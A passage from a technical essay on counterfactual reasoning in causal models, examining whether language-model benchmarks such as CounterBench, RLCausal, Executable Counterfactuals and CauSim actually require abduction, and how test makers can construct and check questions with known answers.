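Lawyers already rely on a version of the lower limit. Without confounding, the limit is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, or how many times as common the harm is among exposed people as among unexposed people. Courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding a defendant responsible, which guarantees a PN above 1/2 when there is no confounding. Tian and Pearl point out that this rule is conservative, since PN may exceed 1/2 at a lower relative risk.

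Further measurements narrow the range but rarely reduce it to a single value. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026), which still starts from Tian and Pearl's bounds, cites a study of 192 breast-cancer patients by Kuroki and Cai. They bounded the probability that an outcome would occur with the treatment but not without it, first for all the patients together and then within groups of similar patients. Grouping lowered the upper limit from 0.237 to 0.168, while the lower limit remained 0.

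### What a benchmark question has to state

Many causal problems are given as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and a table of probabilities for each variable. For the trial, the graph has one arrow from X to Y, and the table for Y gives a probability of 1/2 that Y is 1, whether X is 0 or 1. All three models fit this description, since an arrow allows an effect without requiring one. A test question that gives only this graph and table has no correct answer if it asks about the patient who recovered.

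The test maker can remedy this either by writing out the equations, including the hidden variables, as in the pump story, or by declaring a convention for turning a table into an equation. Different conventions give different answers. Suppose that 90 per cent of patients recover with the drug and 30 per cent without it. Under a shared-draw convention, each patient has one hidden number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and recovers if it is below the recovery rate in the relevant row. A patient who recovered with the drug has a number below 0.9, so the probability that it is also below 0.3, meaning the patient would have recovered without the drug, is 1/3. Under a separate-coins convention, each row has its own hidden coin, and that probability is 0.3. Tian and Pearl's bounds allow anything from 2/9 to 1/3. An answer key that requires two correct decimals would mark one of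 these answers wrong. If both recovery rates were 50 per cent, the shared-draw convention would give 1 and the separate-coins convention 1/2.

A programmer can easily adopt a convention without noticing. Drawing one random number for each variable and comparing it with the relevant row adopts the shared draw, while drawing a number for every row in advance adopts separate coins. The two programs produce data with the same distribution, and differ only when somebody changes X and reruns them with the same random numbers.

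Even when the evidence reveals the noise exactly, the counterfactual answer may remain undetermined. Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity*, compare two models in which X and the noise U_Y both follow the bell curve with mean 0. In one, Y = U_Y. In the other, Y = U_Y when X is positive and −U_Y when X is negative. Because the bell curve is symmetric, the two models produce the same distribution of data. If we observe X = 1 and Y = 2, abduction gives a noise value of exactly 2 in both models. But had X been −1, Y would have been 2 in the first model and −2 in the second.

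Keeping the noise fixed does not by itself determine how a patient's actual and imagined outcomes are related. All three models of the trial keep their noise fixed between the actual and the imagined case, yet the two outcomes always agree in the no-effect model, always differ in the flip model, and are independent in the separate-coins model. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual Spaces*, let the modeller choose how much two worlds share, from complete independence to exact agreement. They object that structural causal models, by definition, make the worlds share as much as possible. Even that much sharing leaves the two outcomes independent in the separate-coins model, because the coin that would decide the imagined outcome had no influence on the actual one.

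### Abduction with separate coins

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate-coins convention for RLCausal, a set of generated questions about causal graphs. This is convenient because each row of a table becomes one hidden coin, so the tables determine a single answer to every question.

However, it also limits what abduction can reveal. A variable's outcome is evidence only about the coin for the row that was in use, so all the other coins keep their original probabilities. For the patient who recovered, abduction fixes U_1, but the imagined case uses U_0, about which nothing new is known. The counterfactual answer is therefore the same as the interventional one, P(Y=1 | do(X=0)). Someone who resamples the noise, the error that gave 1/4 instead of 4/7 for the pump, still answers this question correctly.

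Abduction matters again when some variable uses the same row of its table in both worlds. Suppose that X affects M and M affects Y, that every row of every table gives a probability of 1/2, and that we observe X = 1, M = 1 and Y = 1. We want the probability that Y would have been 1 had X been 0. M now depends on an unseen coin, which gives 1 half the time. When M is 1, Y uses the same coin as before, which we know gave 1. When M is 0, Y uses an unseen coin and is 1 half the time. The probability is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, whereas resampling everything gives 1/2. To catch resampling under this convention, a test needs questions with an intermediate variable like M, or with a hidden common cause that the evidence makes more or less likely.

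In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) gives a reason beyond convenience for using the convention in causally complete models, where the variables include every cause and only chance is left over. In such a model, nothing remains that could link a patient's outcome with the drug to the same patient's outcome without it. Only one of these outcomes ever occurs, and treating them as independent ensures that the hypothetical one carries no information about the actual one. Beckers proves that this account agrees with an earlier one by Sainyam Galhotra and Joseph Halpern on ordinary counterfactual questions.

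The assumption that the two coins are independent fits real patients poorly. Pearl takes the noise to represent details the researcher has left out, such as a person's physiology and medical history. A strong constitution could well lead to recovery with or without the drug, and then the two coins would not be independent. Beckers accepts that the semantics is useful in practice only where someone can establish that nothing has been left out, chiefly for systems that people have built, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes.

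Beckers applies this approach to language models in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025). A language model receives a prompt and samples a reply, and the counterfactual question is what it would have replied to a different prompt. If sampling uses separate coins for each prompt, the counterfactual probabilities equal the observational probabilities of the model's replies to that other prompt, though the two are answers to different questions. An engineer might object that the sampling uses a pseudo-random number generator, which could be rerun from the same starting point with the new prompt. Beckers regards the generator as an implementation detail. Rerunning it could give different probabilities, and the choice between the two readings depends on what the person asking wants to hold fixed.

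### Does a benchmark test counterfactual knowledge?

The hierarchy theorem concerns the limits of observational and experimental data. A prompt that states all the equations and the noise probabilities contains far more information than such data, and Bareinboim and colleagues note that anyone who has the mechanisms can compute the counterfactual answers directly. One can therefore argue that a correct answer shows only that the language model carried out a procedure on the given equations, not that it knows what would have happened to anything in the world.

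Lu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that supplying the full model removes the difference in knowledge between Pearl's levels, but they argue that the levels still require different reasoning. An observational question requires working back from an effect to its causes, an interventional question requires working forward from a cause, and a counterfactual question requires both. The order of difficulty also changes. In their setting, observational questions are harder than interventional ones, because inferring causes from an effect usually takes more calculation than setting a variable and following the consequences.

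The setting also differs from the theorem's. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim and colleagues describe an environment governed by a complete causal model, while the agent has only a partial description of it, such as a graph. In a benchmark of this kind, the agent receives the complete model.

The argument seems right about prompts that state the equations in full. Such tests still aren't trivial, because every wrong procedure for the pump question, with its answer of 1/4, 4/5 or 1, also started from the complete equations. A language model may be unable to choose the right procedure from a description in words. But a benchmark maker would be wrong to describe a good score as evidence that a language model has reached the third level of Pearl's hierarchy, because stating the equations removes the obstacle that separates the third level from the second.

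When a prompt gives only a graph and tables, the answerer has to assume how the noise determines the outcome. Someone who answers 1 where the key has 1/2 may have reasoned correctly from the shared-draw convention. A language model that has learned from many examples to assume separate coins will match the key, but it has learned the test maker's habit.

Where people already agree on the mechanism, a test could also demand knowledge of the world. Suppose a ball rolls off a table one metre high and lands after about 0.45 seconds, and the test asks how long it would have taken from two metres. The answer, about 0.64 seconds, requires the law of falling bodies, which the question does not state. Bareinboim and colleagues mention Newtonian physics and molecular biology as fields in which researchers may know the mechanisms well enough to answer such questions. For most questions about patients,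 accidents or economies, nobody has the equations needed to write an answer key.

### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid thinks that claims of this kind should have no place in science. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000), he argues that nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome or check the assumptions a model makes about it, even though the conclusions may depend on them. In the drug trial, the answer to whether the patient would have recovered anyway depends entirely on which of the three models we choose, and no data favour one over the others.

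Dawid accepts questions about what would happen if someone took a certain action. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he distinguishes these hypotheticals, which he describes as a kind of forecasting, from counterfactuals. We can test a forecast about aspirin by giving people aspirin, but we cannot go back and give it to someone who did not take it yesterday. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), Dawid and Stephen Senn add that it makes sense to say a patient has a definite outcome under each treatment only if the present state of the universe determines its future. Even then, events after the treatment could affect the outcome.

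Defenders of counterfactuals accept part of this. In the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Peng Ding thinks Dawid is right about the joint distribution of the two outcomes but wrong about each outcome separately. Data can refute a claim about how many patients recover with the drug or how many recover without it, but not a claim about how many would recover in both cases, which is the quantity t that the trial left open.

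Ilya Shpitser and Pearl go further in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012), arguing that we need the theory of counterfactuals to tell which ones are testable and which assumptions would make the others testable. If all the equations are linear, for example, data can determine every counterfactual. This answers the charge that the questions are meaningless, but the assumption still has to be justified. Tan and colleagues' two models show how hard that is, since one is linear and the other is not, yet they produce identical data.

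Dawid's objection that counterfactuals about patients are untestable does not apply to benchmark answers from a constructed model. When a program generates the case, the researcher can store the value of every hidden variable, change X, run the program again with the stored values and compare the two outcomes. Anyone who doubts the answer key can repeat the run. The assumptions are not in doubt either, because the researcher wrote them.

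That reply does not apply to a real basement, because nobody can rerun last Tuesday with the pump off. Even a language model that had mastered the three steps could not narrow the manager's range of 3/7 to 6/7 unless somebody opened the pump and found out how it works.

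## Counterfactual wording that needs no abduction

A program that can rerun a stored case can also run a new one, so a test maker who has the counterfactual answer to a question can easily get the interventional answer too. For many questions phrased as "what would have happened", the two answers are the same, so a language model can answer correctly without inferring anything about the hidden conditions of the case.

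### When the two answers agree

The two calculations differ only in how they weight the contexts. A counterfactual answer uses P(u | e), the probabilities after the evidence, and an interventional answer uses P(u), the probabilities before it. The evidence changes the answer only if it shifts weight between contexts that lead to different outcomes after the intervention.

A counterfactual question needs no abduction if no noise is hidden. Suppose the prompt is: "There was no storm. The operator started the pump, which had a faulty seal, and the floor got wet. Would the floor have been wet if somebody had disabled the pump?" The prompt gives the full context. Disabling the pump, which sets X to 0, leads to no leak and a dry floor. The wet floor adds no information because the equations already imply it, so a question about disabling the pump on the next such day would have the same answer.

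Vashishtha and colleagues make the interventional versions of their questions by revealing the hidden value in this way. In one of their word problems, an office lunch costs $68 a tray, with a 14 per cent discount on the trays and a service fee for each one. Six trays come to $353.88, and the question is what 11 would have cost. If the prompt gives the fee as $0.50, the solver can ignore the total for six trays and calculate 11 × 68 × 0.86 + 11 × 0.50 = $648.78. If the prompt omits the fee, the solver must first work it out from that total.

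The answers also agree when the evidence concerns only variables that the intervention cannot change. Suppose a rain gauge outside the basement reads high on nine stormy days in ten and on one calm day in ten. It read high yesterday. Would the floor have been wet if somebody had disabled the pump? The reading raises the probability of a storm from 1/4 to 3/4, and with the pump disabled only a storm can wet the floor, so the answer is 3/4.

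The matching interventional question is about future days with a high reading: if an engineer disconnects the pump, how often will the floor be wet on those days? The answer is again 3/4, because disconnecting a pump has no effect on a rain gauge. In symbols, if X has no influence on Z, then

P(Y_x = y | Z = z) = P(Y = y | do(X=x), Z = z)

The manager could estimate the right-hand side by disconnecting the pump on random days and looking only at the days with a high reading. The answerer still has to reason from the gauge to the weather, but a forecast would require the same reasoning. If we instead know only that the pump ran, the counterfactual answer is 2/5. No experiment with a disconnected pump can reproduce that figure, because a disconnected pump never runs.

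Finally, evidence about variables that the intervention does change may still be uninformative about the noise that matters afterwards. Suppose that the pump stayed off all day and did not leak. Would it have leaked if somebody had switched it on? A running pump leaks if and only if its seal is faulty. An idle pump never leaks, so the day's events are no evidence about the seal. The answer is 1/2, the same as for a pump that somebody switches on tomorrow. The patient who recovered in the separate-coins model is another example, because the recovery was no evidence about the coin for the untreated case.

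With the same evidence and intervention, a question about the floor does need abduction. The pump stayed off, so there was no storm. The floor would therefore have been wet only if the seal was faulty, which has probability 1/2. On a new day with the pump switched on, a storm could also wet the floor, so the probability of a wet floor is 5/8.

### CounterBench

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 1,200 yes-or-no questions. Each prompt describes a series of events, some of which cause others, then asks whether the last one would occur if something earlier were different. The events have nonsense names such as "Ziklo", so that a language model cannot rely on what it learned in training about real causes. The rules are deterministic, each prompt has five to nine events, and "yes" is the correct answer to exactly half the questions. Four of the five question types have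 250 questions each, and the "backdoor" type has 200.

The team tested ten language models, first with a plain prompt and then with CausalCoT, a step-by-step method that Jin and colleagues devised for CLadder. CausalCoT has the model list the causal relations, classify the question, collect the given facts and write the problem formally before solving it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

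| Model | Plain prompt | CausalCoT | CausalCoT, backdoor questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 75.8 | 60.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9 | 74.2 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 71.0 | 58.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.8 | 64.2 | 61.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4 | 59.8 | 50.0 |

With a plain prompt, most models did about as well as guessing. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five types, which guarantees a score of 50 per cent. The oldest models could not always follow the longer instructions, and one of them, Babbage-002, fell to 9.8 per cent because most of its replies were neither "yes" nor "no".

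Chen and colleagues print one example story for each type. The table below treats "together cause" as "and", so an event with two causes needs both.

| Type | Story | Change | What the answerer has to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and so on to Y | No X | Nothing |
| Joint | A similar chain in which some events need two causes | No X and no V3 | Nothing |
| Nested | A similar chain | No X, and then also no V4 | Nothing |
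| Conditional | X and V1 together cause V2, which leads to Y | No X, with V1 observed | Nothing |
| Backdoor | V1 causes X, and X and V1 together cause V2, which leads to Y | No X | Whether V1 occurred |

The basic, joint and nested examples require only forward reasoning. The answerer removes an event and follows the rules to the end of the chain. In the nested example, the second assumption adds nothing, because V4 cannot occur without X.

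The conditional type needs no abduction either, although it includes an observation. In the printed example, the observation is of V1, which X does not influence, so it works like the rain gauge. Chen and colleagues define the type as Y_x(u) given Z_x(u) = z, where Z_x is the value of Z after the change to X. Conditioning on what happens after the change is an interventional calculation. A question that needs abduction conditions on the actual value of a variable that X influences. For example, if the pump actually leaked, the probability that the floor would have been wet without it is 2/5. By contrast, no context satisfies the condition that the pump leaks after somebody has disabled it.

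In the backdoor type, the prompt doesn't state whether V1 occurred, but we can infer that it did, because X occurred and V1 is its only cause. This inference doesn't affect the answer in the printed example, where V2 needs both X and V1 and so would not occur without X. If either cause were enough, V2 would still have occurred without X, because V1 had occurred, and a correct answer would depend on inferring V1 from X. Under the same rule, a new case in which somebody prevents X would have no definite answer, because the prompt doesn't state how often V1 occurs.

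The three models with the highest averages under CausalCoT all did worst on backdoor questions. Some of those questions may need this backward step, but the stories may also just be harder to follow, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Chen and colleagues include these questions for a different reason, to test whether a model can distinguish real effects from spurious correlations. Their example is a manager who launches a marketing campaign in a busy season. The timing could seriously mislead someone estimating the campaign's effect from sales records, but a CounterBench prompt contains rules instead of records, so the answerer has no correlation to misread.

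The paper's main example is an irrigation system that switches on when the weather is sunny and the soil is dry. Abduction would not help answer a question about different weather, even if the state of the soil were not reported. On a sunny day, the system's behaviour shows whether the soil is dry, but under a cloudy sky the system would be off either way. On a cloudy day, the system is off whether or not the soil is dry, so whether it would have come on in sunshine remains a guess. The same is true of any rule that joins one visible cause to one hidden condition by "and" or "or", unless the hidden condition also has another visible effect. In the pump model, the storm has one because it starts the pump.

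### Does CounterBench test abduction?

Vashishtha and colleagues argue that some tests, including CounterBench, use counterfactual language but don't require abduction. These tests give the answerer full information about the causes, so it only has to change the input and solve the problem again. The researchers say such tests overestimate how well language models reason counterfactually.

Chen and colleagues, however, define every question in terms of a context u that stays the same when X changes, as Pearl does, and their prompting method, CoIn, has an explicit abduction phase. The model extracts the stated relations and facts, infers the underlying conditions from them, applies the change, traces the consequences and then checks the whole chain. With CoIn, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 89.9 per cent of the questions correctly, including 98.4 per cent of the basic ones and 74.5 per cent of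 the backdoor ones. In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues also classify CounterBench, CLadder and *Executable Counterfactuals* as tests of counterfactual reasoning in Pearl's sense.

The formal definition is correct, but it does not show that the questions need abduction. Y_x(u) is a third-level quantity when u is hidden, but computing it is routine when the prompt supplies everything in u that affects the answer. Including an abduction phase in the prompt does not show that the questions need one either, because a basic question leaves nothing to infer. CoIn's higher scores could come entirely from more careful forward tracing and the final check. Judging by the printed examples, four of the five question types need no abduction. The backdoor type could support questions that do, although the printed example is not one.

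The low scores of 2025 therefore point to a more basic weakness than the paper's title suggests. In the error analysis, 86 per cent of the mistakes under CausalCoT were cases where the model identified the causal relations correctly but then predicted Y wrongly. Most of these models were losing track of a short chain of stated rules. Vashishtha and colleagues' charge of overestimation applies to a model that does well on CounterBench, since a model can do well there without being able to infer a hidden condition.

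### Altered rules, invented histories and rewritten stories

Researchers also call a task counterfactual when it replaces a familiar rule with an unfamiliar one. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave language models 11 standard tasks with a default assumption changed, such as addition in base 9 instead of base 10. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, it is 100, because 7 + 2 gives 0 with 1 to carry, and so does 2 + 6 + 1. The models managed many of the altered tasks but did consistently worse on them than on the originals.

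Vashishtha and colleagues point out that the base is a variable that the prompt sets, do(base = 9), and that nothing is hidden. They add that many researchers who write such tests are studying robustness or bias and never meant "counterfactual" in its causal sense.

These tasks measure whether a model follows a stated rule that conflicts with a practised one. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets a reward for correct answers. When the questions contained premises that contradict known facts, the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent, and that of one with 3 billion fell from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent. In their written reasoning, the models recited the remembered fact instead of using the new premise. This fault is different from resampling the noise, since a model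 could add perfectly in base 9 and still assume new weather when asked about the pump.

Other tests use premises about the whole world. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) present WhatIfBench, a set of open-ended questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. They collected 611 candidates from sources such as the *xkcd* "What If?" site, a forum for people who invent fictional worlds, and an alternate-history site, and kept 220 after review. Of these, 113 are about science and technology, 79 are about history and society, and 28 combine the two.

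Such questions have no single correct answer, so the score measures the quality of the explanation. The judge, GPT-5.4, splits each reply into claims, identifies the causal links between them, and counts the share of links that the reply supports. It also marks the reply from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as staying faithful to the premise, covering the main mechanisms and admitting uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two parts. GPT-5.5 did best of the six models tested, with 64.62 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 56.33. The same company makes the judge and the top-scoring model, which is a reason for caution about the size of the lead.

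Wang and colleagues state that the score for causal links does not fully judge whether a reply is right about the real world. A reply can score well on causal links by clearly describing a mistaken mechanism. But the questions do start from an actual case. Someone imagining a world without smartphones should keep whatever was true in 2007 and did not depend on them, and should use later events as evidence about what people wanted from a phone. WhatIfBench's criteria may reward this kind of inference, but the benchmark has no hidden value to check it against.

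Raghavan and colleagues ask for rewritten stories instead of explanations. Each of the 2,377 short scenarios in their benchmark comes with a request to rewrite it as if one event had been different. In one scenario, a professor has noticed that the night sky is always clear when he listens to classical music on the drive to his observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. The model is asked to rewrite the story with classical music playing. Music does not affect the weather, so the clouds should stay, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the sky was clear. In another scenario, a surgeon sees a fracture on a scan and schedules an operation, and the model is asked to have him recommend physiotherapy instead. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the bone was intact. This is a backtracking answer, which changes the cause to fit the new decision. The expected rewrite keeps the fracture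 and has the medical staff object.

Both stories state the facts that should stay the same, so the model does not have to infer them. The leading models still averaged only 53.94 per cent, so a task can be hard, and reveal causal errors, without requiring abduction. The two failures come from changing a known background fact rather than failing to infer an unknown one, which would be a failure of abduction.

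### Hypotheticals and counterfactuals in people's judgements

Psychologists have tested whether people treat questions about a possible future differently from questions about an alternative past. Gerstenberg (2022), in *What would have happened?*, showed people clips of colliding billiard balls. Some judged whether ball B would go through a gate if ball A weren't there, a hypothetical question. Others judged whether ball B would have gone through if ball A hadn't been there, a counterfactual question. A block in front of the gate moved in some clips and stayed put in others, which made the two kinds of judgement differ. In a second experiment, people judged whether ball A had caused ball B to go through. Their answers closely followed the counterfactual judgements, but the hypothetical judgements did not predict them.

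Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg found the same pattern with decisions in *That was close!*. A player has ten time steps to reach a star by a red or a blue path, while doors on the paths open and close at random. Before anything happened, fifty people judged whether the player would win on a given path. Another fifty watched the whole game, including the doors on the path not taken, and then judged whether the player would have won on that path. In one game the player lost on red because the door never opened, while the blue door opened just in time.

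In games with doors, the first group's answers stayed near the middle of the scale. The second group was confident in almost every game because they had seen what the doors did. In the game without doors, both groups were sure that the player would win. Another fifty people judged whether the player had won or lost because of the chosen path, and the counterfactual simulation explained their answers better than the hypothetical one.

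The doors in this game act as noise. People who saw the outcome of that noise kept it fixed when they imagined the other path, and without any noise the two questions had the same answer. But these people had watched the doors, so they did not have to infer their state. The experiments are good evidence that people carry events from the actual case into the imagined one, but little evidence of how well people infer events they did not see. For test makers, they also suggest that "would have" means something to people because it refers to an actual case. If a prompt has no chance events, the reader has nothing to carry over, and the phrase only changes the tense.

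### A check for any question

A test maker can check whether a question needs abduction by comparing its counterfactual answer with the interventional one. To calculate the interventional answer, they drop every stated fact about the variable that changes or anything it influences, keep the other facts, such as the rain gauge reading and any noise values the prompt reveals, and calculate the outcome for a new case. For the day when the pump ran and the floor was wet, the interventional answer is 1/4 and the counterfactual answer is 4/7, so the question needs abduction. For the pump that stayed off and might have leaked, both answers are 1/2.

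Sometimes the interventional answer does not exist. If the fee is unknown, nobody can work out the cost of 11 trays without the total for six. This counts as a difference from the counterfactual answer, since the evidence is needed. In a basic CounterBench question, however, the only fact to drop is that X occurred, and dropping it does not change the answer.

The check also catches questions that call for abduction but happen to have the same answer without it, such as the numerical one about X, Y and Z, where both answers were 3. The test maker can fix a question like that by changing the observed value of Z.

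In many of these benchmarks a program generates the questions, so it can also run the check on every question and report a separate score for those where the answers differ. A single total can be misleading, because if the two answers are the same on 80 per cent of the questions, a model that always gives the interventional answer scores at least 80 per cent.

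## Building questions whose answers are known

A program with a causal model it can run can generate thousands of counterfactual questions and compute the answers. *Executable Counterfactuals* and RLCausal both use such generators. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) describes another, in which a language model writes the causal models as Python programs. The three generators differ in where they get their causal models and how they grade answers, but they construct questions in roughly the same way.

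### The construction

1. Draw a model: a set of variables, an equation for each, and the probabilities of the noise values.
2. Draw a context, meaning one value for every exogenous variable.
3. Run the model in that context. The result is the actual case.
4. Choose which facts about the actual case to disclose as evidence.
5. Choose an intervention, usually one that gives a variable a value it did not actually have.
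6. List every context that fits the evidence.
7. Rerun the model in each of those contexts with the intervention in place, leaving the noise as it was.
8. Collect the outcomes. Together they form the valid-answer set. Adding up the weights of the contexts behind each outcome gives its probability.
9. Discard the question if the hidden values make no difference to the answer.
10. Put the model, the evidence and the intervention into words or code, and ask for the outcome.

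Steps 6 to 8 are abduction, action and prediction, carried out by listing contexts as in the tables for the pump.

### A question in code

The function below is an example from Vashishtha and colleagues, except that it now returns the remainder after division by 6, written `% 6` in Python. Their training functions end with a remainder of this kind so that several hidden values can explain the same output. The hidden r is a whole number from 2 to 8, each equally likely.

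```python
def f(x, r):
    if x > 15:
        if r < 5:
            result = x + r
        else:
            result = r * x
    else:
        result = r - x
    return result % 6
```

The question is "With x = 20, the function returned 4. What could it have returned if x had been 10 and everything else had stayed the same?" The table shows the function's outputs for all seven values of r.

| r | Result at x = 20 | Remainder | Fits the evidence? | Result at x = 10 | Remainder |
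|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 4 | Yes | −8 | 4 |
| 3 | 23 | 5 | No | −7 | 5 |
| 4 | 24 | 0 | No | −6 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 4 | Yes | −5 | 1 |
| 6 | 120 | 0 | No | −4 | 2 |
| 7 | 140 | 2 | No | −3 | 3 |
| 8 | 160 | 4 | Yes | −2 | 4 |

Only 2, 5 and 8 fit the evidence. With x set to 10 they give 4, 1 and 4, so the valid-answer set is {1, 4}. The outcome 4 has probability 2/3 and the outcome 1 has probability 1/3. Two lines of code produce the answer key:

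```python
fits = [r for r in range(2, 9) if f(20, r) == 4]
answers = {f(10, r) for r in fits}
```

Replacing `fits` in the second line with `range(2, 9)` would resample the noise, and the set would contain every remainder from 0 to 5. Without the final remainder, the seven outputs at x = 20 would all differ, so the output would determine r and the question would have a single answer.

Suppose the generator originally drew r = 5. Rerunning that context gives 1, which is what would really have happened. Accepting only 1 would still be unfair, because the answerer is told only that the output was 4. The values r = 2 and r = 8 explain that output equally well, and rerunning with either one gives 4.

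Changing x breaks no causal law, because x has no causes inside the function. A backtracking reader who changes as little as possible also keeps r and gets the same set.

Two details of the wording could still make the question ambiguous. The prompt has to state the range of r, because if r ran only from 2 to 4, only r = 2 would fit and the only answer would be 4. The sample prompts from Vashishtha and colleagues pass r to the function as an argument without giving its range. The rule for remainders of negative numbers also matters, because the remainder of −8 is 4 in Python but −2 in C. An answerer who reasoned correctly but used C's rule would answer −2 and −5.

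### Where the models come from

For *Executable Counterfactuals*, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 drafted eight code templates for training and three or four for each test set, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each template has gaps for whole blocks of code, such as a condition or the body of a branch, and smaller gaps for numbers and operators. Two functions from the same template can therefore differ in structure as well as in their numbers. The researchers run each function to catch errors and drop any that closely resembles another.

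One test set has the same kind of if-else functions as the training data, and another has longer ones. A third has three hidden numbers instead of one, and a fourth uses loops. In one printed loop question, the loop runs x times. Each time, the function adds r and the round number (counting from 0) to one total and twice the round number to a second total, then subtracts 5 from the first total if the first is larger than the second. After the loop, it adds the two totals, divides by 5 and drops the remainder. With x = 10 it returned 36, and the question asks what it could have returned with x = 8.

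The output is 35 for r = 8, 36 for r = 9 and 37 for r = 10, and no other whole number gives 36. So r is 9 and the answer is 23, even though the question gives no range for r. An answerer who is told r traces eight rounds once, while one who has to work it out may need to trace ten rounds for every value they try. The counterfactual version therefore requires more arithmetic as well as an extra kind of reasoning, and either could explain a lower score.

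For the word problems, a program builds a chain of calculations and leaves one quantity out of the story. The missing quantity may be a flat fee, a fee for each item, or the number of extra items bought at a known price, such as dessert boxes at $3 each. The program then sets the story at an office party, school fundraiser or similar event.

In CauSim, GPT-5 writes a program with one variable and its noise, then adds one variable at a time until there are ten. At each step, it first writes a plan from a summary of the existing variables and links. It then writes the code from a second prompt, which shows in full only the functions that need changing. A checking program rejects a candidate if its causal links form a cycle, a variable has no links, the same noise feeds more than one variable, or the code crashes.

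Astorga and colleagues build causal models in small steps because language models do badly at writing large ones in one go. When they asked GPT-5 for twenty connected variables at once, 50 of 100 attempts met the requirements, and most of the failures had the wrong number of variables. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, succeeded in 5 of 100 attempts, and most of its failures had variables that were not all connected. The checks confirm that a program is a well-formed causal model. They don't cover whether its medical content is true, because a test of reasoning does not need it to be.

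Some CauSim models are about medicine, and one shows how well the construction can work. A patient's risk score is the sum of four parts:

- exposure: minimal 0, community 1, close contact 2
- vaccination: boosted 0, primed 1, unvaccinated 2
- innate immunity: strong 0, normal 1, weak 2
- the strain: weakened −1, ordinary 0, hypervirulent +1

The score cannot fall below 0. A score of 0 means no infection, 1 or 2 means a mild infection, 3 or 4 moderate, and 5 or more severe. The strain is hidden, and the three possible strains have probabilities of 20, 65 and 15 per cent.

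In one example, a boosted patient with community exposure and normal immunity had a moderate infection. The observed factors add up to a score of only 2, so the strain must have been hypervirulent. Without vaccination, the score would have been 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 5, a severe infection. An answerer who draws a new strain instead of keeping the hypervirulent one gets a score of 3 or 4 in 85 per cent of cases and wrongly answers "moderate".

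To make a question from a program, CauSim samples a case, hides some or all of the noise and discloses some or all of the endogenous variables. It then tries every combination of hidden values up to a fixed limit. If there are more combinations than the limit allows, it discards the question, because it might have missed a valid answer. The procedure can produce questions with one valid outcome or several, and the main experiments use those with one.

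A program generates RLCausal's questions without a language model. Lu and colleagues start with a random number of unconnected yes-or-no variables, then add more, each with one or two randomly chosen causes, until there are ten variables. Each row of each probability table gets a probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and its own hidden coin flip. For a counterfactual question, the program picks a variable to change and an observation from the variables it influences.

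A variable with two causes has four coins, so a ten-variable model can have as many as 35 coins, far too many for the program to list every context. The program instead builds a twin network and computes the exact probability by variable elimination, which sums over one variable at a time.

| | Executable Counterfactuals | CauSim | RLCausal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Code templates and word problems | Programs with up to ten variables | Random graphs of ten yes-or-no variables |
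| Hidden values | One or three numbers, or a cost | One discrete noise variable for each endogenous variable | One coin for each row of each table |
| Evidence | The output of one run | Some or all endogenous variables | One endogenous variable |
| Answer required | Every possible output | The values of all endogenous variables | A probability to two decimals |
| Marking | Exact set match and F1 | Any valid outcome counts | Within 0.01 |
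| Counterfactual test questions | 2,035 in code | 3,000 in each main test set | 8,000 |

### Discarding questions that need no inference

All three teams filter out weak questions, but their filters make different comparisons. Vashishtha and colleagues change the hidden cost in a word problem and check whether the final answer changes. If it doesn't, they generate a new problem. This catches problems in which the hidden cost never enters the calculation.

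CauSim has an optional filter that removes questions in which the intervention leaves the outcome unchanged, but it does not check whether the answerer needs the evidence. In the paper's printed example of a counterfactual prompt, the only variable, ZY, was true. The prompt sets ZY to false and asks for its value. The hidden text that determines ZY has ten possible values, eight of which fit the evidence, but the answerer needs none of this because the prompt already states that ZY is false. The question would still pass the filter because ZY changed from true to false.

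Any counterfactual question in this format about a one-variable model has the same fault, and such models supply a tenth of the questions in the main test sets. A printed word problem has a similar weakness. In it, a café sold three sandwiches, each with two or three pieces of bread, and "the factual record says 3". The question sets the total number of pieces to 9 and asks how many each sandwich had. The answer is already in the record, and a reader can also get it by dividing 9 by 3.

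Lu and colleagues remove questions in which the observation and the intervention together leave the target variable's probability unchanged after rounding. A small drug model in the style of RLCausal shows what this filter can miss. Half of the patients take the drug. Of those, 80 per cent recover, compared with 40 per cent of the others, so 60 per cent recover overall. The drug also makes some patients drowsy.

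Suppose we learn only that a patient was drowsy, and are asked whether this patient would have recovered without the drug. Drowsiness is evidence about whether the patient took the drug, but not about the coin for recovery without it, so the answer is 40 per cent, the same as the interventional answer. Because this differs from 60 per cent, the filter keeps the question even though it needs no abduction.

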